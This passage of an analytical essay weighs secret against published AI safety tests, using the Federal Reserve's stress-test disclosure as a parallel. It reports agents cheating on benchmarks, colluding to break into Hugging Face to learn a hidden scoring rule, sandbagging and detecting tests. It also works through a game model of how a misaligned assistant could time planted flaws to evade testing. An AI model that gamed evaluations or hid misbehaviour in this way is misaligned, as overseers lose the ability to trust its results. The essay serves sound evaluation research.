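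In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of its models every year. It would also invite comments on the scenarios and on any material change to the models, and reply to substantive comments before making such a change. The Fed expected this to increase confidence that the test was fair, improve the models through outside criticism, make planning easier for banks, and help investors judge a bank's risks more accurately. Miran (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, supported the proposal for similar reasons, saying that the test had never faced the scrutiny that disclosure would bring. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, welcomed the changes but regretted that it had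 taken a lawsuit to bring them about, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

Barr was the only governor to vote against the proposal. In his dissent, Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimated. He made several other objections that would apply to an AI institute as well:

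- Banks will object to the parts of a model that overestimate their losses and keep quiet about the parts that underestimate them, so each round of comments will tend to make the test easier.
- Banks will invest less in their own risk management and rely on the Fed's models. If they all do so, they may all miss the same risks and crowd into the same assets.
- Changing a model will take so long that the test won't keep up with new risks.
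- The Fed can't take the information back if disclosure turns out to be a mistake, at least until it changes the models substantially.

The Fed adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 29 September 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026) and announced them the next day. Barr again cast the only vote against. The rules largely follow the proposal. They also average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to 鲍's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the averaging begins in 2028, and the Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

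The vote doesn't settle whether disclosure improves the test. The Fed acted under threat of a court ruling, and nobody has yet been able to observe how banks behave under the new rules. Later comparisons will also be difficult, because the Fed proposed easier models when it published them. Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a new model of banks' revenue to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. If banks hold too little capital in the next recession, the cause could be gaming or the easier models.

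The best evidence of gaming comes from the years when the Fed still kept its equations secret. Barr reports that in the late 2010s some banks began to buy "macro hedges". These were short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They offered little real protection, because a bank would have had to keep renewing them as a recession approached and the price soared. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

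Both sides can cite this case. It shows that banks will exploit what they know about a test, and published models would give them more to exploit. But the banks didn't need the equations, since anyone could guess that the Fed would test them against a deep recession. Supervisors caught the tactic by examining what the banks had bought, as Quarles had said they could. An AI institute would have more trouble doing this, because nobody can read a model's weights and see that the developer trained it for the test, the way a bank examiner can read a contract and see that it will expire too soon to be useful.

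The Fed kept some protection against banks adjusting their balance sheets to a known scenario. It proposed to base the test on what a bank held on 30 September instead of 31 December. If it publishes the scenarios after that date, a bank can study them but can no longer change the portfolio under test. 鲍 reports that banks with large trading businesses will also face two sets of market shocks each year, and only the worse result will count. A bank that insures itself against one set of shocks can still do badly in the other.

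Barr proposed separating the test from capital requirements. Ordinary rules would set a bank's capital, and the Fed would use the stress test to look for weaknesses. He argued that the Fed would then have no legal duty to publish its models and could change them freely. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, replied that this was poor policy and inconsistent with the law, according to Banking Dive. An AI institute may face a similar choice. A developer has little ground to demand the questions if its score only prompts further investigation, but if the score decides whether it may release its model, it has a much stronger claim to see and challenge the test, and a court may agree.

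### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Barr's main historical evidence is an earlier public stress test. From 2002, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight used it to set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy or guarantee a large share of American mortgages. The regulator had published the full model as a regulation. The test gave no adequate warning of the losses that followed when house prices collapsed, and the government had to take over both companies in September 2008. Barr says the test had become formulaic and failed to capture the growing risks.

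He cites *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015), which examined the part of the model that predicted losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. The paper found that the regulator never updated the model's equations or the numbers in them while the rule was in force, although the mortgage market was changing, and that the assumed fall in house prices was far too mild. Each fault made the predicted losses much too small.

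Neither fault involved gaming, since a secret model with the same old numbers and the same mild scenario would also have underestimated the losses. Disclosure may have contributed indirectly, because the regulator had written the model into a regulation and couldn't change it without another round of public comment. Barr fears the same delay at the Fed. But the regulator could have published a model and still revised it every year, as the Fed now intends to do. The companies may also have chosen mortgages whose risk the model understated, but the two faults that Frame and colleagues identify are enough on their own to explain a large shortfall.

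The Fed's first year under the new approach gives Barr some support. In February 2026, the Fed kept banks' existing capital requirements instead of updating them with the 2026 test, so it could first consider public comments on the models. The requirements will stay the same through 2027, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, describing this as the stagnation he had warned about. This may be a one-time delay while the Fed deals with comments on all its models at once. If the Fed still puts off updates after that, his explanation of the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failure will look stronger.

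An AI institute that publishes its test can reduce this risk by setting an expiry date for each version, so that an old test stays in use only if the institute decides to keep it. Secret tests need the same rule, because AI models change faster than mortgages and hidden questions can become too easy or irrelevant without anyone outside the institute noticing.

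## How a hidden test stops being hidden

The Federal Reserve could keep its equations secret because it ran the stress tests on its own computers, using data that the banks sent in. An AI institute usually has to send its questions to the developer's computers, because developers rarely hand over a leading model's weights. The score it then reports also reveals information about the questions. And if the model has internet access, it may search for the answers. Whether evaluators can keep the secret, which is the third premise of the case for secret testing, depends on how much each of these reveals.

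### Questions on the developer's servers

Outside evaluators normally reach a proprietary model through an API, which sends their prompts to the developer's servers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators must then rely on the developer's assurance that it isn't logging those prompts. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but it's unclear whether evaluators get this option or how they could check that the developer honours it. The developer also has a legitimate reason to monitor the prompts, because it wants to check that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. And because most outside testing is voluntary for the developer, an evaluator that insists on more privacy may lose its access.

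Trask and colleagues warn that private test data may end up in a developer's later training by accident, even under a no-logging policy and a contract that forbids training on it. Evaluators can avoid this problem with open-weight models by running them on their own machines. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading proprietary model's weights to protect a benchmark. They propose special hardware that would hide the test data from the developer and the weights from the evaluator.

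Some test owners plan for leaks. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has a public set, a fully private set and a "semi-private" set. Its owners use the semi-private set to test models they can reach only through commercial APIs, including OpenAI's o3, and accept that the questions may leak. Even a partly protected set is better than a public one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first showed the model's scores on the public ARC-AGI-1 test set. Anthropic then replaced them with semi-private scores and disclosed that it had trained the model on the public training set and the public test set.

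Random draws slow this kind of leak but don't stop it. Suppose the institute with 1,000 exercises draws a random 100 each time it tests one developer's models, and the developer trains on every exercise that reaches its servers. Each test exposes, on average, a tenth of the exercises the developer hasn't yet seen.

| Earlier tests of this developer | Share of the pool exposed | Score of a model that can really solve half |
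|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 55% |
| 3 | 27% | 64% |
| 7 | 52% | 76% |
| 22 | 90% | 95% |

With a fixed list of 100, the score would reach 100% at the second test.

Logged prompts can also help a developer even if they never appear again. On Chatbot Arena, a developer that hosts its own model can collect every prompt the site sends to that model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In the paper's experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

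Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the result. But the experiment shows why an evaluator should consider the test distribution separately from the prompts drawn from it. A developer couldn't predict the Arena's future prompts, but could still learn what sort of prompt visitors write and what sort of answer wins their votes. An institute that wants to hide its test distribution has to treat every prompt it has sent as a published sample of that distribution.

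The institute can at least find out whether a developer has trained on its exercises. If earlier draws were random, the exercises the developer has received and those it hasn't are equally hard on average. This is the randomized comparison that Recht and colleagues described as ideal for image tests. If the model solves about half of the exercises and the next test includes about 390 of each kind, a 7-point gap passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. The institute can treat a gap of at least that size as evidence that the developer trained on the exercises it received. The comparison won't detect a developer that used the logs only to write similar exercises, because that would raise both scores.

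### What a score gives away

An institute that runs the model on its own machines can keep the test questions from the developer, but it will usually still report a score. If the developer keeps adjusting the model in response to its scores, the model can come to fit those particular questions instead of the skill they are meant to measure, a problem statisticians call adaptive overfitting.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and a developer that knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sheets of random answers. A random sheet has 500 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of √1,000 / 2, or about 16. On average, a sheet's score is about 12.6 above or below 500. The developer keeps each sheet that scored above 500 and reverses every answer on each sheet that scored below. The 100 sheets now average about 512.6 right answers, so each answer is right with probability of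 about 0.5126.

The developer then takes a majority vote on each item. Of the 100 votes, 51.26 should be right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is right with probability

Φ((51.26 − 50) / 5) ≈ Φ(0.25) ≈ 0.60,

where Φ gives the share of a normal bell curve that lies below a certain number of standard deviations. The combined sheet therefore scores about 60% without any knowledge of the subject. If the developer also gives more weight to sheets whose exact scores were further from 500, it can reach about 62%. In general, k random sheets on n items give about Φ(√(k/n)), so 1,000 sheets would give 84%.

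Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analyse a simpler version that discards sheets that score below half, which would give a score of about 57% here. They prove that the false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n). In their simulation, 4,000 answers counted towards a public leaderboard and another 8,000 didn't. The combined sheet did well on the 4,000 and no better than chance on the 8,000.

Hiding the questions as well as the answers doesn't prevent this. The developer can submit small programs that turn the text of any question into an arbitrary yes or no, and then a program that takes a vote among them. Real developers are unlikely to do this deliberately, but the same process can occur by accident if a team tries dozens of small changes to a model and keeps every one that raises the score. Some of those changes improve the model, while others only happen to suit the 1,000 items.

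The institute can slow the leak by reporting scores less precisely, although mild rounding achieves little. If it rounds to the nearest five percentage points, about 11 of the 100 random sheets will still get a score other than 50%. These are the most informative sheets, and a vote among them still reaches about 58% or 59%. Rounding to the nearest ten points almost stops the attack, because only about one random sheet in 600 would get a score other than 50%. But a developer whose model scores close to a rounding boundary, such as 75%, could still learn from small changes that push the score across it. Readers of the institute's report could also no longer tell a model that solves 76% of the exercises from one that solves 84%.

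Reporting fewer scores works better. With ten random sheets instead of 100, the developer reaches only 54%. A test with 10,000 items has the same effect but is usually harder to produce.

Blum and Hardt's solution is a leaderboard rule called the Ladder. It shows a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a certain margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. The tenth random sheet has a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far and the hundredth has a one-in-100 chance, so only about five of 100 sheets would set a record even without the margin. With five useful scores, the attacker reaches about 55%, barely above the 54% or so expected from the luckiest single sheet. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's worst possible error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, however cleverly the participant chooses them.

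Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. It produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary method, though little overfitting had occurred in that contest. They suggest that people who only check whether their latest entry clearly beats their previous best are already, in effect, following the Ladder. This may help explain why Roelofs found so little overfitting on Kaggle.

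Later work found limits to the method. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder needs about a million items to guarantee an error of at most one percentage point, although it may do better in practice. The protection also fails if a participant can open a new account for every submission. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that needs only one account. The attacker adds one component at a time to an entry and keeps those that make the score jump, since the Ladder reveals the actual score at each jump. The researchers tried this on data with scrambled answers, where there was nothing to learn, and all ten components the attack selected matched the hidden answers by chance.

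*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes another approach, in which people can use a public dataset freely but can reach the hidden one only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. It reports the public result if the hidden result is close to it, and otherwise reports the hidden result with some random noise added. Suppose a model gets 85% on an institute's public exercises. If it gets 84% on the hidden ones, the developer would be told only "85%", but if it gets 70%, the developer would be told a number near 70%. The developer would learn little about the hidden exercises until its model had begun to overfit the public ones.

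An institute that tests each model once before release reveals very little about its test through the scores. The risk of revealing more is greater if developers can use the hidden test while they are still building the model. A developer that submits a version every week for a year would get 52 scores. On a test of 300 yes-or-no items, that could be enough to raise a random guesser's score from 50% to 66%.

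### Choosing which result to show

A developer can inflate its reported score without learning anything about the test items, by testing many times and hiding the failures. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions this way before releasing Llama 4.

If 27 models are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the best score should be about two standard deviations above the average. The gap grows slowly after the first few models, from 0.85 standard deviations for the best of three to 1.5 for the best of ten and 2.5 for the best of 100.

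Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points from luck alone. Their own simulation is harder to use because the paper reports a benefit of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

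Real versions aren't identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and users benefit if the developer releases the better version. Only the part due to luck is misleading, and it disappears when someone tests the winner again. However, Singh and colleagues say there was no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public.

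Chatbot Arena had fresh, unpredictable prompts, so neither secrecy nor randomization prevents this kind of gaming. Randomization can even make it easier. The safeguard test from the inspection game catches a neglected safeguard 80% of the time. If a developer that neglected its safeguard can take the test three times, with a new random draw each time, and report only the best result, it has a 49% chance of passing. With 27 attempts, a pass is almost certain. A fixed list would give the developer fewer chances to pass by luck, because the same safeguard would tend to fail on the same items.

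Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every result, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Publication is more important, because readers who can see all 27 scores can allow for luck. An institute that wants to keep unreleased models confidential could publish the number of attempts and retest the chosen version on a newly drawn test. The same steps also work when a developer wants a low score, for example on a test of hacking ability, and reports the worst of several results.

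### Agents that search for answers

Evaluators give agents tools and internet access to find out what they can do in realistic conditions, but the same access lets agents find published solutions. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. In SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can repair real software, some agents looked at later versions of the code that already contained the fix.

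An evaluator can search the records for such cases and correct the score. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. An improved detection system flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent run. Anthropic added the leaks to its blocklist and reran those questions. The agents still answered eight correctly, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the best single-agent run, the improved system found three unintended solutions that the earlier one had missed. Anthropic marked all three wrong without a rerun, which also lowered that score by 0.24 percentage points.

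These corrections are tiny, and so are most of the cheating rates that CAISI found in its own records. On SWE-bench Verified, Hamin and Edelman report that agents succeeded by looking up newer code in at least 0.1% of records and by disabling checks in at least 0.2%. These figures are minimums because detection systems can miss cases, as Anthropic's first one did. Cheating may also become more common. In a study cited by NIST, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered benchmark tasks so that no honest solution existed. Some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more.

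An agent can't look up walkthroughs for unpublished questions, because none exist. But an agent with web access can expose a hidden question by typing it into a search engine or pasting it into an outside service. The evaluator then has to trust the owners of those sites as well as the developer. The evaluator could cut off internet access, but the results would be less informative about a model that will have access in normal use. A compromise is to give the agent a saved copy of part of the web, with anything about the test removed.

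Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators review the records of each test, close loopholes in the tasks, and tell the agent clearly what it may do. They also want everyone who uses a benchmark to give agents the same tools and restrictions. Otherwise a model that obeys an unstated rule can score lower than one that doesn't.

### Agents that search for the scoring rule

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI described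 as highly persistent.

Within hours, the agents had found a shortcut that produced the required data for any task. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up this check, so the agents could have submitted their shortcut answers and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to discover how the scoring worked and how to deceive it. They broke into Hugging Face partly because they hoped its private data would contain clues.

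METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Nearly all showed some interest in the scorer. About 60% seemed to be mainly trying to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% to find solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't check these classifications in detail and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Still, the classifications fit the agents' behaviour, since some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments that would tell the others more about the scoring.

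Hiding a scoring rule may give agents a reason to look for it. Information about the rule is useful to an agent only if it could change what the agent does next. An agent that can solve the task honestly has little to gain from it, but one that has only a shortcut may investigate the rule to find out whether the shortcut will pass.

However, if OpenAI had told the agents how it really scored them, they would probably have submitted the shortcut answers, and the test would have greatly overstated their ability. If OpenAI had used the check and described it fully, the agents would have known exactly what they had to get past. Publishing a rule removes the reason to investigate but makes cheating easier to plan. The agents also knew from their instructions that only the intended flaw counted and that they would fail if they used another method.

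The impossible tasks seem to have mattered more than the secrecy. METR cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, and says that impossible tasks drive agents to look widely for ways to cheat. These tasks were included unintentionally, since it can be difficult to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. They leave an agent no honest way to succeed, but an evaluator could provide one by giving full credit for a well-supported report that a task is impossible.

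One incident without a comparison group can't show how much uncertainty about scoring contributed. An evaluator could test this by giving two groups of agents the same tasks in a securely isolated environment, telling only one group how the scoring works, and comparing how often each group tries to inspect or alter the scorer. If disclosure made little difference, the evaluator could keep the details secret without worrying that secrecy provokes attacks.

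In the meantime, an evaluator can tell agents what counts as a legitimate solution while keeping the answer keys and the details of its checks secret. It should also run the scorer on a system that the agents can't reach, and be careful about where it stores its questions. The agents in this incident got into private datasets on Hugging Face, so an evaluator that keeps a hidden set on an outside platform may have to protect it from the models it is testing. UK AISI has already seen a model try to reach its evaluation systems during a test.

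### Rotation, retirement and limits on submissions

If the institute retires every exercise after one use, a developer that logged the exercise can't use the answer in a later test. If each test used 100 exercises, the pool of 1,000 would last for ten tests. An institute that tests 50 models a year would have to write 5,000 exercises a year.

The institute can manage with far fewer exercises by recording which developers have received which ones. If the 50 models come from ten developers with five models each, 500 exercises are enough, because the institute can send each one once to every developer. This cuts the writing by 90% but assumes that exercises don't pass between developers. They might if two companies use the same contractor, or if one trains its model on another's output. As a compromise, the institute could send each exercise to at most three developers, which would require about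 1,700 exercises a year.

A developer that fails a safety test needs to know what went wrong, but detailed feedback on live exercises reveals much more about the test than a total score does. The institute can give only a total for the live exercises and use retired ones to explain individual failures. It can also let developers practise on a separate set as often as they like and, as Kaggle does, use the hidden set only for the final test.

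A limit on submissions controls both overfitting and lucky selection. A developer who submits random answer sheets and sees exact scores needs about 16 submissions to gain five percentage points on a test with 1,000 yes-or-no items, but only about five submissions on a test with 300. An institute with a small test therefore needs a stricter limit. The limit should cover a whole company, including its subsidiaries, for the same reason that Kaggle disqualifies contestants who secretly open extra accounts. Exceptions are reasonable when a developer has fixed a fault and needs a retest, if the institute records the earlier failure and draws new exercises.

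These measures protect individual test items better than they protect the distribution the items come from. A developer that has received 300 retired hacking exercises knows roughly which subjects the institute covers and how it writes its exercises, and can produce thousands of similar ones for training. The institute therefore has to introduce new kinds of exercise from time to time, as well as new exercises of the same kind.

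## Models that recognise a test they have never seen

A model can recognise a test without having seen any of its questions. Suppose the institute writes a new hacking exercise about an invented company with three employees, one server and a file named "secret". Real companies are messier than that, so a model may infer that nobody's data is at stake. The fourth premise of the case for secret testing is that hiding the items also stops a model from behaving specially under test. Whether it does depends on what the institute wants to prevent:

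- The model knows the question from its training data.
- The model recognises that it is in a test, which is evaluation awareness.
- The model guesses what the test is for, rightly or wrongly.
- The model behaves differently from how it would in real use.

Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from learning them in advance. It also removes a clue, since a model that recognises a question from a published benchmark can infer that it is being tested. An invented company in the test scenario is another clue, and secrecy does not remove it.

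A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and a test can mislead evaluators even if the model believes it is real use. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a realistic test in which a model designs a company's security system. The model behaves naturally, but its users will later give it a different job in cybersecurity, and evaluators can learn little from the result about how it will behave in that job.

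Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. On a test of ability, it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also look for the answers, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it identified BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key (Anthropic, *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp*, 2026).

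### A model that can't tell tests from real use

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a game between an evaluator and a model that may have harmful aims. In the game, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 test tasks and, if it sees no misbehaviour, releases it to do 10,000 real tasks. On each task, the assistant can write secure code or plant a security flaw. The company thinks there is a 50% chance the assistant is misaligned, meaning it prefers to plant flaws in real use.

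The analysis applies to any model that behaves as if it were planning, much as Volkswagen's emissions software did, even if the model has no desires or consciousness.

Suppose a misaligned assistant plants a flaw in 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances. It has a 0.99^1,000 chance of passing all the tests, or about 0.004%, so an assistant that passes is almost certainly safe. An assistant that adapts to the testing will do better. If it can't tell tests from real tasks and remembers nothing between them, it has to use the same probability p of planting a flaw in both. It then expects to plant

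(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p

flaws in real use, where the first part is its chance of passing the tests. This is greatest when p is 1/1,001. If the assistant can always recognise a test, it behaves well in all 1,000 and plants a flaw in every real task.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Chance that an assistant that passes is misaligned | Flaws in 10,000 real tasks, if released |
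|---|---|---|---|
| Plants flaws in 1% of tasks regardless | 0.004% | Less than 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Adapts, but can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | About 10 |
| Adapts and always recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

Perfectly realistic tests therefore catch most misaligned assistants and force the rest to misbehave rarely. If evaluators ran 2,000 tests instead of 1,000, the assistant would halve its rate of misbehaviour, so it would still have a 37% chance of passing but would plant only about five flaws after release.

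These numbers are for an assistant that gains nothing from doing honest work after release. If an honest task is worth even a thousandth as much to it as a planted flaw, the same formula gives zero planted flaws, because the assistant has too much to lose by failing a test. If it would rather stay unreleased than do honest work, it takes more risks.

### How giveaways undo the deterrent

Few tests look exactly like real use. To see how much a small difference matters, suppose that a test can come at any time, including after release, and that misbehaviour gains a model 1 in real use and costs it 20 in a test. If 5% of episodes are tests and nothing distinguishes them, misbehaviour is worth

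0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05

on average, so good behaviour pays.

Now suppose that nine in ten of the tests carry a giveaway, such as the tiny invented company. Out of every 1,000 episodes, 950 are real, 45 are tests with the giveaway and 5 are tests without it. The model behaves well whenever it sees the giveaway. Of the 955 other episodes, only 5 are tests, or about 0.5%. Misbehaviour in one of these is now worth

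950/955 − 20 × 5/955 ≈ +0.89,

so the model misbehaves in every episode without a giveaway.

The institute would see the model fail 5 of its 50 tests and might conclude that it misbehaves 10% of the time, when it actually misbehaves in all real use. More tests of the same kind wouldn't correct that estimate. They could restore the deterrent, but only if the institute ran one test for every two real episodes, instead of one for every 20.

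A model could recognise all 50 tests even if they were secret and freshly drawn, because they share a feature that gives them away. A new draw from the same pool will have that feature too. So how closely the tests resemble real use matters more here than whether anyone has seen them.

Real use can also contain signs that it is not a test, such as a long history of genuine work that no evaluator could convincingly fake. Kovařík and colleagues show that a misaligned model may then behave well in every test and wait for such a sign. Applied to the game with the coding assistant, their model implies that waiting is the best plan once more than about one real task in 1,000 carries a sign that never appears in tests. If 2% of real tasks carry one, the assistant plants 200 flaws after release, and no number of tests will catch it beforehand.

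The opposite case, where tests often contain giveaways but real tasks almost never do, is less dangerous. The model's best evidence of real use is then the absence of a giveaway, so it misbehaves whenever it sees none, as in the example with the invented company. The institute can catch it with the few tests that look real. An institute that blocks a release after a single failure should therefore put its effort into a few very realistic tests.

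### How well models recognise tests

Li and colleagues collected 746 records of model conversations and coding work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the records and answered questions about whether each one came from a test. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones.

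This measures how well models can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues selected the questions that worked best for each model, and they distinguish this ability from a model's tendency to consider unprompted whether it is being tested and act on that. Some of the test records came from benchmarks that developers use in their published safety reports. A model may have seen some of those in training, so it could be worse at recognising tests that have been kept secret.

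The choice of real conversations also affects the score. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed came from which model had written the replies. All the judging models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more realistic than those with other models. An evaluator who compared tests only with conversations with Opus 4.5 would make every model look better at recognising tests.

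Researchers with access to a model's internals can check whether it distinguishes tests from deployment without asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each. The activations therefore contain information that distinguishes the two, but the models may not use it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that claims about safety benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

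Test recognition is easiest to measure by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported a rise from 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for some experimental models. But Li and colleagues cite research, also from Apollo Research, in which Sonnet 3.7 reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs on tests of scheming, so the percentage depends heavily on the test. It is also a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

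Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI using fictional scenarios, originally developed by Anthropic, that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese models' evaluation awareness in these scenarios rose from almost zero to close to that of US models in a few months. Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). The reasoning produced by DeepSeek's V4 Pro described the scenario as probably fictional.

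Neo Research attributes the rise to a general improvement in ability. But Anthropic's scenarios are well known, and the newer models may have read about them in training. Testing the models on new scenarios of the same kind could separate the two explanations. If the models recognised the new scenarios much less often, secrecy would help more than the headline figures suggest.

### Recognising a test and guessing its purpose

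OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how the company's agents behave in safety tests and in real use. It covers long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in comparable real situations, some by a wide margin, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models put on their best behaviour in tests.

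Part of the gap may exist because the tests were harder than the real decisions. Hsu and Arnesen matched the tests to real decisions that involve a similar distinction, but people who write safety tests tend to look for hard cases. The gap was largest, though, for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose, which suggests that misunderstanding also contributed.

Their second experiment used the same tests and changed only what the agent was told, which avoids the problem of difficulty. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a substantial one. The rate moved in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

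Telling an agent that it is in a test wouldn't change its behaviour if it had already worked that out, so unchanged behaviour doesn't show that recognising a test is harmless. Hsu and Arnesen could check this by looking separately at tests that agents rarely recognise, where the announcement would give them new information.

An agent's guess about a test's purpose can matter because the same action may look good or bad depending on what the test measures. For example, an agent that has to clear disk space might find a folder marked "do not delete". It may delete the folder if it thinks the test measures persistence, or stop and ask if it thinks the test measures caution.

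*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found a similar pattern in chatbots. It separates reasoning in which a model suspects a test of its ability, such as whether it can follow a strict word count, from reasoning in which it suspects a test of whether it follows its guidelines. The paper reports that Qwen3-32B's compliance with requests from the FORTRESS dataset was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the model suspected a test of ability. An evaluator who counted both kinds of suspicion as "evaluation awareness" could miss two opposite effects because they cancel out in the average.

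This may help explain why other experiments disagree. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed thoughts about evaluation from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they added them. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, made models more or less aware of a test by altering their internal activations. This changed how the models behaved on safety tasks, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

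### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

The newest models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. The clearest evidence comes from a small experiment with a honeypot, a task in which the evaluator plants an obvious opportunity to cheat. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

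The result seems to conflict with OpenAI's, in which announcing a test changed little. The difference may be that the line added here also states the test's purpose. A model that reads "measures agent behaviour" can guess that the evaluator cares about how it solves the task, not just whether it does. Replacing the line with one that announces a benchmark of coding speed would test this explanation. If Fable 5.2 then cheated about a third of the time again, the stated purpose would explain the fall in cheating, and the two studies would agree.

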